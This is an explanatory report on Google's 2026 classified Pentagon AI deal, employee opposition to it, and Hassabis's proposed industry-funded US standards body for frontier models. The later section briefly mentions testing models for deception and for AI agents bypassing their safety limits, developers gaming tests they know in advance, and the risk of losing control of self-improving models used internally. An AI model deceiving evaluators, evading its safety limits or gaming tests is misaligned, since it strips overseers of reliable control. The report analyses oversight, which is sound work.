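Google signed a classified AI deal with the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. The next day, Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) relayed the main term, that the Pentagon could use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The Information, a technology news site, had learned this from a person familiar with the matter. The deal gives the Pentagon access through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to a model. The military uses its classified networks for mission planning, intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, among other work.

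Google confirmed that the agreement exists. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), it said it supported government agencies "across both classified and non-classified projects". A spokesperson told Bloomberg that Google had amended an existing contract, but it is less clear which one. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) identifies it as the $200 million contract, while The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports that the company called the new terms an extension of a November agreement.

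On 1 May the Pentagon confirmed agreements with SpaceX (which by then included xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The networks are at Impact Level 6, for classified data, and Impact Level 7, for top-secret and other highly sensitive information. The Pentagon said the technology would support warfighting, intelligence and office work, and expected it to "augment warfighter decision-making". DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies already had the security approvals to begin.

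The details are less certain. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* notes that the full contract is classified, and The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* attributes the phrase "any lawful government purpose" to one anonymous source. However, Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) cites a second source who confirmed "all lawful use", and the Pentagon's announcement is consistent with that wording. Evidence for the clauses on surveillance, weapons, vetoes and safety settings comes mainly from The Information's reporting, although Google's public statements closely match the first two.

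Congress did not have the text either. On 6 July Warren asked Hegseth to provide the full terms of the agreements with all eight companies by 20 July and to say whether they were identical. She complained that the Pentagon had disclosed only that the agreements permitted lawful operational use. In September The Intercept had one contract for OpenAI's classified work and was still waiting for the government to produce Google's.

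### "Should not" and "shall not"

In one sentence, the leaked text names two uses that Google's system is "not intended for" and "should not" serve. The first is domestic mass surveillance. The second is autonomous weapons, including the choice of targets, without "appropriate human oversight and control". To a casual reader, this looks like a ban.

In a contract, "shall not" normally creates a duty. If the Pentagon had agreed that it "shall not" use Gemini for mass surveillance and then did so, it would be in breach, and Google could seek a remedy or perhaps end the service. "Should not" expresses a preference, and Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, wrote that the phrase "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon". "Not intended for" is even weaker, because it describes only what Google had in mind. Google could not enforce the sentence, though an officer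 or military lawyer who objected to a particular use could cite it in an internal argument.

The sentence would have had other problems even with stronger verbs. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, told The Information that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person approves each strike after a target is identified and before the order to fire. The condition about oversight also comes at the end of the sentence, after both uses, so a lawyer could apply it to surveillance as well. The sentence would then not discourage mass surveillance of Americans that had appropriate human oversight. The word "domestic" also leaves out people in other countries.

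The permission for any lawful purpose therefore matters more than the limits. Warren points out that no US law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and that it regularly acquires huge commercial datasets that include Americans' personal information. Searching such data with AI might be lawful even if most people would call it mass surveillance.

The government can also change some of its own rules, so a supplier that accepts "any lawful purpose" accepts whatever uses that phrase later covers. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, orders the Pentagon to update that directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The memorandum also directs agencies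 to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies.

Another reported clause gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. This is defensible, because a company that could halt a military operation would have a power that no voter gave it, and armies do not usually let the makers of their trucks or radios decide where that equipment goes. But a contract can ban certain uses without giving the company a veto over operations. The Pentagon had already signed a contract with Anthropic that contained such bans. Google could have asked for the words "shall not" in its own contract and still left every operational decision to commanders.

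### Safety settings and OpenAI's terms

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, and usually add filters that check users' requests and the model's answers. The Information reported that Google agreed to help adjust its filters when the government asks. Bullock thinks the contract appears to oblige Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the Pentagon from doing something lawful.

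Some adjustment of safety filters is reasonable, because a filter designed for the general public might block a bomb-disposal team's questions about explosives, and a military customer would have little use for a model that refused to discuss weapons. The important question is who decides when Google and the Pentagon disagree. Under the reported terms, Google adjusts its filters at the Pentagon's request, whereas OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own safety mechanisms.

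OpenAI announced three red lines with its February agreement, according to the newsletter Memorandum. Its models could not carry out mass surveillance of Americans, direct autonomous weapons independently, or make high-stakes decisions that require a person's approval. OpenAI later called the deal "opportunistic and sloppy" and said it had agreed on changes, including an explicit ban on using its systems to spy on Americans.

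| Subject | Google, April 2026, as leaked | OpenAI, 2026, by its own account unless noted |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Any lawful government purpose | The same basic permission, according to Transformer |
| Surveillance | "Should not" be used for domestic mass surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans; a later change explicitly prohibits spying on them |
| Autonomous weapons | "Should not" be used for them without appropriate human oversight and control | Models may not direct them independently |
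| Safety settings | Google helps adjust them at the government's request | OpenAI keeps full discretion |

Google's terms look weaker than OpenAI's, most clearly on safety settings. But the comparison relies on leaked language from Google's contract and on OpenAI's description of its own deal, which OpenAI had an incentive to present favourably. Warren asked whether OpenAI's February wording was still in force on 1 May. Less is known about the terms of xAI's agreement than about either of these deals.

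### What Google can see on a classified network

On an ordinary cloud service, a customer's requests go to the supplier's computers, where the supplier can log them, scan them for misuse and suspend the account. Privacy commitments limit how much suppliers do this for government customers.

A classified network is cut off from the public internet, so the model has to run on computers inside the network, and the requests and answers stay there. The Next Web notes that Google therefore cannot see what military users ask, what Gemini answers or what they decide based on its answers. The Pentagon has a good reason for this arrangement, since a list of an officer's questions could reveal an operation before it happens.

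A Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that providing access to its models "stops short of" developing bespoke ones for the Pentagon. Google does contribute less to any one use by providing access than by building a bespoke model. But providing access doesn't give Google any oversight, because an API determines how software connects to a model, not who can read the traffic.

A supplier could still learn something in other ways. OpenAI said it would place engineers with security clearances in classified settings, and the July 2025 contracts provide for some exchange of information. But in each case the Pentagon controls what it reveals. A cleared engineer who saw a troubling use could not simply describe it to an ethics committee whose members lacked clearances.

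Google cannot easily weigh the benefits against the harms. When it signed, its reviewers had to judge every lawful use at once, from formatting a memo to selecting a target, without knowing how often each would occur. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who used to advise the Pentagon, gave DefenseScoop some reason to expect mostly routine uses. She described the department as "a world of paper" in which staff print briefing material and fill in rigid forms, and called the expansion of classified AI "necessary and, frankly, inevitable". She may well be right about the typical use, but the harm from a few mistaken strikes could outweigh the benefit of much time saved on paperwork.

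Google also would not find out if its estimate was wrong. In its 2025 Principles, Google promises monitoring after launch, which would let it revise its judgement. But on a classified network, the Pentagon could move Gemini from drafting reports to recommending targets without Google making a new decision or even knowing about the change. If the Pentagon had also asked for looser filters, the system in use would differ from the one Google's staff tested.

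Google could defend its agreement by pointing out that arms manufacturers do not watch their products in use either, and rely on military law, the chain of command and elected governments to prevent abuse. Hassabis's remark about democratically elected governments comes close to this argument. But relying on those safeguards means trusting the customer, which is different from the case-by-case judgement that Lue described to staff in January. Google can make that judgement before a sale but can hardly repeat it once the model is on a classified network.

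### The drone contest and Google's review process

The best evidence that Google's review process sometimes stops military work is the company's withdrawal from a Pentagon contest in February 2026. The contest offered $100 million in prizes for technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google's entry was among the successful submissions, but on 11 February the company told the government it was withdrawing, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Bloomberg saw records indicating that the decision followed an internal ethics review.

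Google officially gave a different reason, a lack of "resourcing", and its spokesperson said the company wanted to concentrate on work where its models were most effective. According to the fuller text of Bloomberg's report, reproduced in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, the spokesperson did not address questions about an ethics review. The same records show that several Google workers on the project were disappointed by the withdrawal.

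If the ethics review was decisive, Google gave up a chance at substantial prize money and further military work over a project that its competitors were willing to pursue. The Pentagon picked OpenAI, xAI and Palantir, among others. Anthropic also applied, having decided that its proposal did not cross the company's red lines, but the Pentagon did not select it. Google was therefore more cautious about this project than Anthropic, which the Pentagon would soon blacklist for its caution.

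The later stages of the contest called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and for control of the drones from "launch to termination". Reviewers could see from that description that the product was close to a weapon, but the classified agreement gave them no such description. The agreement also does not appear to stop the Pentagon from lawfully using Gemini for part of the same job, such as turning a commander's spoken order into instructions for drones.

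Google says it assesses hundreds of government opportunities each year, so its reviewers may have rejected other projects besides the drone contest. The company does not publish those decisions, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that in October outsiders were still questioning its oversight of such work. Google's two choices in early 2026 are close to what its 2018 exclusions would have produced, since those would have allowed a general-purpose model and probably ruled out a system for commanding armed drones. But Google no longer publishes such a rule, and it attributed the refusal to a lack of resources, so a later management could enter the next drone contest without breaking any promise in the AI Principles.

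## Employee opposition and the limits of internal checks in 2026

Google's employees pushed the company out of Project Maven in 2018. In the spring of 2026, some employees tried to stop the classified Pentagon agreement, or at least to get firm limits written into it. They petitioned the company's chief scientist, signed a court brief, drafted contract terms and wrote to Pichai, but Google signed the agreement anyway. Most of what outsiders know about the campaign inside Google DeepMind comes from Alex Turner, the research scientist who resigned over the deal. His account is detailed and gives dates, but he was a party to the dispute, and outsiders cannot easily check what he says about private conversations.

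### The petition to Jeff Dean and the court brief

In January 2026 federal immigration officers killed two people, and Turner learned that Google sold cloud services to agencies in the officers' department. He wanted Google to end those sales. In late February, when the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its contractual limits, he turned to military contracts as well. On 26 February he posted a message in DeepMind's internal discussion channel urging the company to stand with Anthropic. The message drew more than 125 heart reactions. Turner wrote privately to the people who had left them because he understood that Google frowned on organising in large internal channels.

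Turner collected signatures for a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a co-leader of the Gemini project. About 250 people in Google DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two. The petition's request on surveillance covered only Americans, matching Anthropic's red line. Turner later regretted asking for so little before any negotiation had started.

Turner chose Dean because he thought Google could withstand losing a hundred research engineers but not Dean, who had been there almost from the beginning. A group of senior people threatening to leave together would also have been easier to divide, because management could offer some of them large retention bonuses and the others would back down once a few accepted. Dean had also signed the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, so in Turner's view he had already agreed, in a sense, to leave if Google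 sold its AI to the military without limits.

Dean took one public step, signing an amicus brief (a submission to a court from people who are not parties to the case) after Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March. The non-profit Protect Democracy organised the brief, in which AI professionals at competing laboratories supported Anthropic's technical and policy concerns. Turner says that 18 people from Google DeepMind signed, eight of them at his prompting, and that he also brought the brief to Dean. Turner urged Google's lawyers to file a brief for the company, since the government could later threaten Google with the same blacklisting. Google did not file one, although Microsoft did.

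The brief had some effect, mainly on the Pentagon. The New York Times reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google. They remembered its withdrawal from Project Maven, and the staff signatures added to their worry that it might pull out again. Employees had made Google a less attractive supplier for a while, but they had not persuaded its management to want different terms. A company trying to win over a doubtful customer may be less inclined to ask for restrictions.

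### Turner's framework

Turner expected Pichai to answer a general objection with a general promise, so he wrote out what Google could offer the Pentagon. He drafted 25 pages on vacation days and got comments from experts in military and surveillance law. He later published a version that any AI supplier could adopt, *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026).

Under the first of its two red lines, a supplier's AI could not form part of a system that selects and attacks targets unless a person controls each attack. That person must be identifiable and legally accountable, and must independently judge the target and the danger to civilians. A system that recommends targets too quickly for anyone to assess them properly does not meet this standard, even if an officer nominally approves each one. Turner exempted logistics, most research and automatic defences against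 incoming weapons. Google's agreement, as leaked, mentions only "appropriate" human oversight and leaves the Pentagon to decide what is appropriate.

The second red line concerns surveillance. An agency could not use the AI to turn bulk data, including data bought from a commercial broker, into profiles, threat assessments or risk scores of people it had not already singled out on specific facts. To analyse an American, or anyone on US soil, the agency would need a judge's approval. The rules for people abroad are looser. In a war zone, for example, an army could use AI to identify unknown people, provided that any later attack on them complied with the first red line.

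Turner tied both red lines to where the model runs. For work that might involve targeting or profiling, the supplier would have to keep a connection to the system, monitor its use and be able to suspend service within 72 hours. On networks cut off from the supplier, customers could have only single-purpose models, for tasks such as translation or predicting when equipment needs repair. Engineers would first remove the models' other abilities as thoroughly as they could, and each licence would expire after a year. Google's agreement puts a general-purpose model on a network cut off from the supplier, where Turner would have allowed only these limited ones.

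A review body of seven senior staff would check contracts against the red lines. The chief scientist would appoint at least four from AI research, two from teams that work with government customers and one from outside research and engineering, such as a specialist in the law of war. They would have ten working days before signature to review any contract close to a red line, and could take ten more. Routine contracts could go ahead at once.

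The body could not block a contract. If it found one in breach, the chief scientist or chief executive could still proceed but would have to explain the decision to the body in writing. If at least six of the seven members still objected (five in a case about targeting), they would send the dispute to a committee of the company's board. The body's only binding power would be over the monitoring system, which nobody could weaken without its approval.

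Every year the review body would tell all employees who worked on the AI how many contracts it had reviewed, how many it had found in breach and how often management had overruled it. The report would leave out the arguments and any classified detail. An employee could ask whether a particular project complied, and could refuse to keep working on it if management had overruled a finding against it. To abolish or weaken the body, the company would have to give 30 days' notice and disclose every unresolved finding. Turner designed that rule so that nobody could remove the body as quietly as Google had removed its 2018 exclusions.

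This would have been a considerable improvement on the 2025 Principles, because particular people would have had to record any breach of the framework. But Turner relied on embarrassment inside the company to enforce it. A chief executive who could ignore hundreds of staff signatures could probably also ignore an unfavourable number in an internal report. The framework also depended heavily on Dean. Turner addressed this by having the body's chair take over the chief scientist's role if the chief scientist left, a provision Google would have needed within five months.

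Turner agrees that the Pentagon would have rejected these terms. He thinks Google could then have walked away, and that a refusal by a company of its size, added to Anthropic's, might have encouraged others in the industry to resist. Management would have had to weigh that possibility against how Anthropic had just been treated.

### From Hassabis to the policy staff

On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean at Google's headquarters and proposed that Dean head the review body. By Turner's account, Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. Turner tried for about a week to reach Hassabis through the management chain, and on 1 April he messaged Hassabis directly.

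Hassabis told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. According to Turner, neither answered at first. After a reminder, one of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed excited by the proposal but warned that he would not hear back for months. Turner replied to the senior staff that Google might not have months, since the Pentagon's deadline for putting "any lawful use" language into its contracts was 8 July. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions. They did not reply, and Google signed the agreement on 27 April.

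Turner concedes that there may have been a legitimate complication he did not know about. Most large companies would take a long time to act on an unsolicited proposal from a research scientist, and DeepMind's policy staff could not have imposed contract terms on Google Cloud. Turner also knew of one senior person who was working hard to stop the deal. But other senior managers had assured him throughout March that Google's leaders cared about these issues and would not accept an "all lawful use" deal. He circulated a memo predicting that they would accept one, citing the company's many government contracts and its exposure to antitrust cases. They did, and the managers' confidence had probably made opposition seem less urgent.

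### The letter to Pichai

A larger group of employees made a last appeal to Pichai in the days before Google signed. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), published on 27 April, the day of the agreement, quotes their concern that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes". More than 600 employees signed, including over 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents who signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. They told Pichai that the only way to guarantee Google would not become associated with serious harms was to "reject any classified workloads".

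Turner signed, although he thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit to set. One sound reason for the demand is that Google cannot check what customers do on a classified network. But the ban would also have ruled out work that few employees would object to, such as translating documents or defending networks, and the demand left Pichai no compromise to accept.

Turner says that Google never announced the agreement internally and that he learned of it from a group chat at 11.45 that night. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, told Bloomberg that the company had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership. "But it's all left very broad," she said.

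According to Fortune, the Maven protest left Google wary of defence projects for some time. The 2026 letter did not have the same effect, partly because it had far fewer signatures and partly because satisfying it would have required Google to turn down the Pentagon two months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for refusing its terms.

### The resignations

The first departure to attract wide attention was that of René Mayrhofer, who worked outside DeepMind as a director responsible for the security of Android, Google's phone software. In June, *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reported that he was leaving over the company's military AI contracts and had come to see the decision as "unavoidable". Turner resigned the same month. He wrote that he could not stay in good conscience and that he was unable to do any more work once Google had signed. He did not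 move to a competitor, and said he had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. When he published his account that summer, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, Mayrhofer.

Liguori's last day was 20 October. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that she had joined in 2023 to work on routing electricity through power grids more efficiently. She began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, the company's cloud contract with Israel. She stopped working the day after news of the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. In her farewell letter she told colleagues that she no longer believed their technology would have "a net positive impact on society", and that racing to deploy AI agents in present conditions was "a terrible idea". She objected to much more than the wording of one contract,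 so binding limits on weapons and surveillance might not have persuaded her to stay.

Andreas Kirsch, another DeepMind researcher, had resigned earlier in October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for the safe use of AI in military and classified settings, according to EconoTimes. The BBC also reported that other staff had left or were preparing to leave, but gave no total. Google replied that it reviews public-sector contracts against its acceptable-use policies and AI Principles, and that employees have channels for raising concerns. Turner had used several of these channels before he left. In its reply, Google did not explain why its review process approved an agreement whose uses nobody at the company could list in advance.

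Dean left Google in August. Turner welcomed the departure as consistent with the 2018 pledge but noted that no public information tied it to the Pentagon deal. Dean's signature on the brief shows that he sided with Anthropic in its dispute, but not why he left five months later. If he left in protest, he did so too late to affect the deal's terms and without the public explanation that would have put pressure on Google.

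### The union

Staff in Britain sought more lasting influence by asking management on 5 May to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026) quotes the CWU as saying that staff wanted to end the use of Google's AI by Israel and the US military. *Google DeepMind workers vote to unionise after classified Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports a 98 per cent vote in favour, though that figure does not measure turnout. The workers also wanted Google to restore its weapons pledge and create an independent ethics body.

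The union that Google DeepMind's UK workers voted to form would be the first at a laboratory that builds frontier models, according to *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Its influence would not depend on one person's standing with Pichai, as Hassabis's does, and its members could act together if management ignored them.

The newsletter Obsolete calls AI workers "a rare bulwark" when executives give in to the government, and notes that technology companies have mostly kept unions out with generous pay and benefits. These workers are well placed to resist because laboratories compete hard for them. But the CWU's aim was as absolute as the demand in the letter to Pichai, and Google had already signed. Recognition would require management to talk to the union but would not give staff a vote on contracts.

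### Trust or structure

Hassabis had once sought protections that did not depend on anyone's goodwill, including the ethics board and a separate legal structure for DeepMind. According to Turner's article in Transformer, he told his biographer that he then put his energy "into creating real trust", which he called "actually useful". He wanted to help decide safety questions when they arose, and doubted that a governance board would "do the right thing" in a crisis.

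DeepMind's history partly supports him. One of its ethics boards reportedly met only once, and its health division's review panel could criticise but not overrule anyone. Outside board members may know too little to challenge management, and inside members depend on management for their jobs. Someone who understands the technology, attends the meetings and has the chief executive's trust may well prevent more harm than either kind of member.

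Turner answers that an executive faces the same pressure as a board, with less transparency and worse incentives. Executives own shares, have friends at work, and may think of themselves as the person who builds the company. He adds that Hassabis adopted this philosophy only after failing to get the structure he wanted. Above all, Turner questions what Hassabis's position has achieved, because he considers Google's terms close to the weakest he could imagine, and weaker than OpenAI's.

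Kirsch made a similar case in an essay, *Trust is not Governance*, while he still worked at DeepMind. He traced the company's record from the 2014 ethics board through the 2018 exclusions and their removal in 2025, and called the Pentagon contract the "litmus test" of Hassabis's bet on trust.

The contract is a less direct test than Kirsch and Turner suggest, because it is not clear that Hassabis opposed it. He had told staff in January that he was "very comfortable" with Google's approach to defence work. If he fought for binding limits and lost, his seat gave him little influence over the terms, but if he agreed with them, he may have had plenty of influence and used it in a way his critics dislike. The second possibility is worse for the theory, because trust in a person protects a limit only while that person still believes in it, whereas a binding rule would have constrained Hassabis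 as well as Pichai. Hassabis insisted on a ban on military use in 2014, and in 2025 he co-signed the post that announced Principles without the weapons exclusion.

### The case for staying

A DeepMind employee who disliked the agreement still had good reasons to stay. Military work is a small part of the laboratory's work, and the people who worry most about safety are the ones it most needs to keep as its models become more capable. If they all left, Google would keep the contract and have fewer people to object to the next one. Turner thought management would barely notice a hundred resignations. Employees were able to make the Pentagon hesitate in March because they still worked at Google, and Google's withdrawal from the drone-swarm contest in February suggests that people inside can sometimes stop a project. Turner accepts that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse.

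He replies that staying is useful only if management believes there is something a person will not accept. He considers this deal the clearest red line the Gemini project is ever likely to face, and if senior staff could not win one binding clause then, he doubts they will later. Each pledge they let lapse also makes their next threat less credible. This is a strong argument against staying silently at the top of the company, but it applies much less to a junior researcher, who made no pledge and has little leverage to lose.

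Hassabis and others who signed the 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons also face a question of consistency. A signatory could argue that Google failed to prohibit such weapons but did not support them, though Turner finds this unconvincing when the customer wants autonomous weapons and Google has given up the ability to refuse. Nobody outside the Pentagon can say whether Gemini has contributed to such a weapon, so it is too early to call the pledge broken, but the signatories can no longer be sure they are keeping it. Turner asks them to explain publicly why staying is compatible with the pledge, renounce the pledge, or resign.

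Hassabis's preference for trust seems inconsistent with his proposal for the rest of the industry, which in effect asked his competitors to accept the kind of board he thought might fail in a crisis. In July, according to Axios, he proposed an outside body to test frontier models, with a majority-independent board that would include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize.

The two views can reasonably be reconciled by treating DeepMind's failed boards as a reason to put oversight outside the company, which can ignore or dissolve its own board but cannot dissolve a regulator. If a rule bound every laboratory, none would lose business to a less careful rival by following it. The outside body would test models before release for dangerous abilities in areas such as cyberattacks, biology and deception. But it would not do what Turner wanted, because a Gemini model could pass every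 test and still go to the Pentagon on the terms that Google accepted in April.

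## From an international body to a US-led standards body in 2026

In interviews earlier in 2026, Hassabis said that in an ideal world researchers would have built AGI in a setting like CERN, and that he could support a pause in AI development if every company and country joined it. Such a pause is hard to arrange because any company or country can prevent it by refusing. He had said in Paris in 2025 that nations seemed to find agreement very difficult. In July 2026 he proposed a plan that one government could begin by itself. The United States would set up a standards body, paid for mostly by AI companies, to test frontier models before release.

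### The events of June 2026

Hassabis had spent months briefing the Trump administration, the heads of other labs and European officials on the plan, according to Axios. In a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading labs and asked for regulation "fleet-footed" enough to keep pace. He and Amodei also called for a US-led coalition at that month's G7 summit in France, according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI*.

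The US government was meanwhile regulating AI case by case. In June Trump issued an executive order for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out mandatory licensing. But the same month the government imposed export controls on Anthropic, which temporarily disabled its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI at first restricted GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis told Axios that the action against Anthropic was "a bit of a wake-up call".

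These interventions help explain why three of his competitors, Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, praised the plan. A company that can lose its best model overnight has a commercial reason to prefer a regulator with known tests and a fixed review period, so their praise is better evidence that they wanted oversight to be predictable than that they wanted it to be strict.

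Google had the same interest, and in June it published its own framework for federal regulation, according to Lawfare. The framework used the same financial model that Hassabis would later use, and called the proposed organisation a "FARO". Hassabis's essay was personal, but unlike his earlier calls for a CERN or an IAEA, it matched a position Google had already taken.

### How FINRA works

The model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by the American brokerage firms it polices. According to the Cato Institute (2026), people from the industry write the rules, inspect firms, investigate possible violations and discipline offenders, and can expel members. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA, reviews its rules and keeps authority over the most important decisions.

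Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, quotes Mark Thomas, a supporter of the model, who points out that membership is mandatory and the rules bind members like law. A firm that disagrees with a decision can appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court, but it can't escape the rules by leaving.

### The essay of 14 July

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis kept FINRA's model of industry funding and federal supervision but put off making it compulsory. He argued that the body would need substantial funding to attract first-rate technical staff and pay for the computing power for large-scale testing. Its board would include open-source representatives alongside the independent majority he described to Axios.

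The standards body would define frontier models as those that score above certain thresholds on benchmarks it chooses, whichever country they come from and whether or not their developers publish the weights. Weaker models, such as those from startups or universities, would be exempt. A threshold based on ability would still cover strong models as they become cheaper to train. However, nobody knows whether a model qualifies until someone tests it, so a developer could avoid the label by keeping a strong model to itself.

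The body would test for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It would also look for signs of deception and for attempts by AI agents to bypass their safety limits. Federal agencies and the US National Labs (government research centres, some of which design nuclear weapons) would help with national-security tests. AI laboratories that qualified would be encouraged to publish technical details of their models, protect them against theft, vet key staff and fund enough safety research.

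Hassabis expected the tests to change often, perhaps every quarter at first. The body would initially develop them with the laboratories and later write its own secret ones. A company that knows the tests in advance can train its model to do well on them without making it any safer.

Laboratories would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Trump's June order has the same period, so the main change at this stage would be that a specialised body did the testing. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company could hand over a model a week before launch and still do what Hassabis asked, but the testers would have much less time.

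Hassabis wrote that "formalisation could quickly follow" once the tests had proved "effective and robust". A frontier model would then have to pass them before a company could deploy it in the United States. He did not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or what score would count as a failure. Every participant would have an interest in those decisions. A laboratory with a model close to release, for example, could argue that the tests were still too unreliable to be binding.

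The body could also become stricter if the danger grew, to the point of "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". Hassabis mentioned this in a single clause and did not describe how it would work. He also said little about other countries, only that the American effort would be a "strong starting point" for shared international standards and would ideally lead the world to a consensus on the most serious risks and on giving everyone access to the benefits.

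### Comparison with the 2025 scheme

The table compares the essay with the joint laboratory, inspectorate and "technical UN" that Hassabis had described early in 2025.

| Subject | Three-part scheme, early 2025 | Standards body, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Many countries | The United States first; AI companies take part directly; international standards might follow |
| Joint research | A CERN for AGI | None |
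| Inspection | A body like the IAEA would monitor unsafe projects | Tests of models that companies hand over shortly before release |
| Enforcement | Not described | Voluntary at first; later, a model that failed could not be deployed in the US market |
| Military use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though federal agencies would help test for national-security risks |

Hassabis had become more specific about enforcement and much less ambitious about everything else. He dropped the joint laboratory and did not mention CERN or the IAEA in the essay. An IAEA-style body would look for dangerous projects anywhere, including ones that a government or company wanted to hide, whereas the standards body would inspect products that companies brought to it.

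The new plan is closer to the home-government testing that Google recommended in March 2025 than to Hassabis's own proposals from that spring. It also avoids the checkpoints on development that Google had opposed, because the test comes just before deployment. But Hassabis added a mandatory test and the possibility of a slowdown, neither of which Google had asked for in 2025.

By July it was Altman who wanted an "IAEA for AI". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his version as a US-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, and would use access to frontier models and markets to make them comply. Amodei wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block dangerous models from the day it opened. Hassabis's plan would have been the easiest of the three to start, because it didn't need a treaty and was voluntary for companies at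 first.

The tests would not have restricted Google's April 2026 agreement with the Pentagon, because they concern a model's abilities, not its customers. It is also unclear whether installing a model on a classified network would count as deploying it in the US market.

### Industry influence

Critics worried most about companies paying for their own regulator. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. Vinh Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the US standards agency, NIST. The three note that FINRA requires public board members to outnumber industry members, but that people still worry about "composition drift", in which the public members acquire conflicts of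 interest.

An independent majority on the board would therefore help but not solve the problem. The body would also depend on the companies for computing power, early access to their models and, initially, advice on the tests. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies now grant outsiders access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. Evaluators who could lose that access have a reason to soften their criticism.

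Smaller companies fear that the largest ones will write rules that suit themselves. Axios notes that the leading laboratories already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process. In September, Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Hassabis's exemption for weaker models partly addresses this complaint, but a small company would lose the exemption once it built a model good enough to compete, and would then have to pass tests that its rivals had helped to design.

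The best argument for industry funding is that a regulator without it may be unable to do the job. Frontier models change faster than federal agencies usually write rules, and private laboratories can pay researchers more than the government does, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd*. A body well funded by the companies could hire some of those researchers and revise its tests several times a year.

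Nguyen and colleagues suggest a way to get most of that benefit. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, while the people who define "safe" and "tested" would take no money from the AI industry. This is a better design than Hassabis's, because computing power is the main expense and companies have the most reason to influence the definitions. Measurement would still be a problem. Nguyen and colleagues argue that there is no settled science of testing frontier models, and that a certificate issued on one date is weak evidence about a system whose developer keeps changing it. Hassabis's quarterly updates would keep the tests current, but a model could still change between assessments.

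### Models used only inside a company

The 30-day review begins when a company plans a release. After the essay appeared, Eli Tyre, who writes about risks from AI, asked whether a company would be exempt if it never released a frontier model and used it only to develop even more powerful AI. Aaron Scher, who researches AI treaties, made the same criticism and thought much of the risk lies in such internal use.

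This gap is especially awkward for Hassabis because he himself wrote in the essay that people would need strong safeguards to keep control of AI systems that improve themselves. A laboratory would probably use such a system first on its own research, where it would be most valuable. By the time the standards body received the model for testing, the company might have been using it for months and might already have trained its successor with it.

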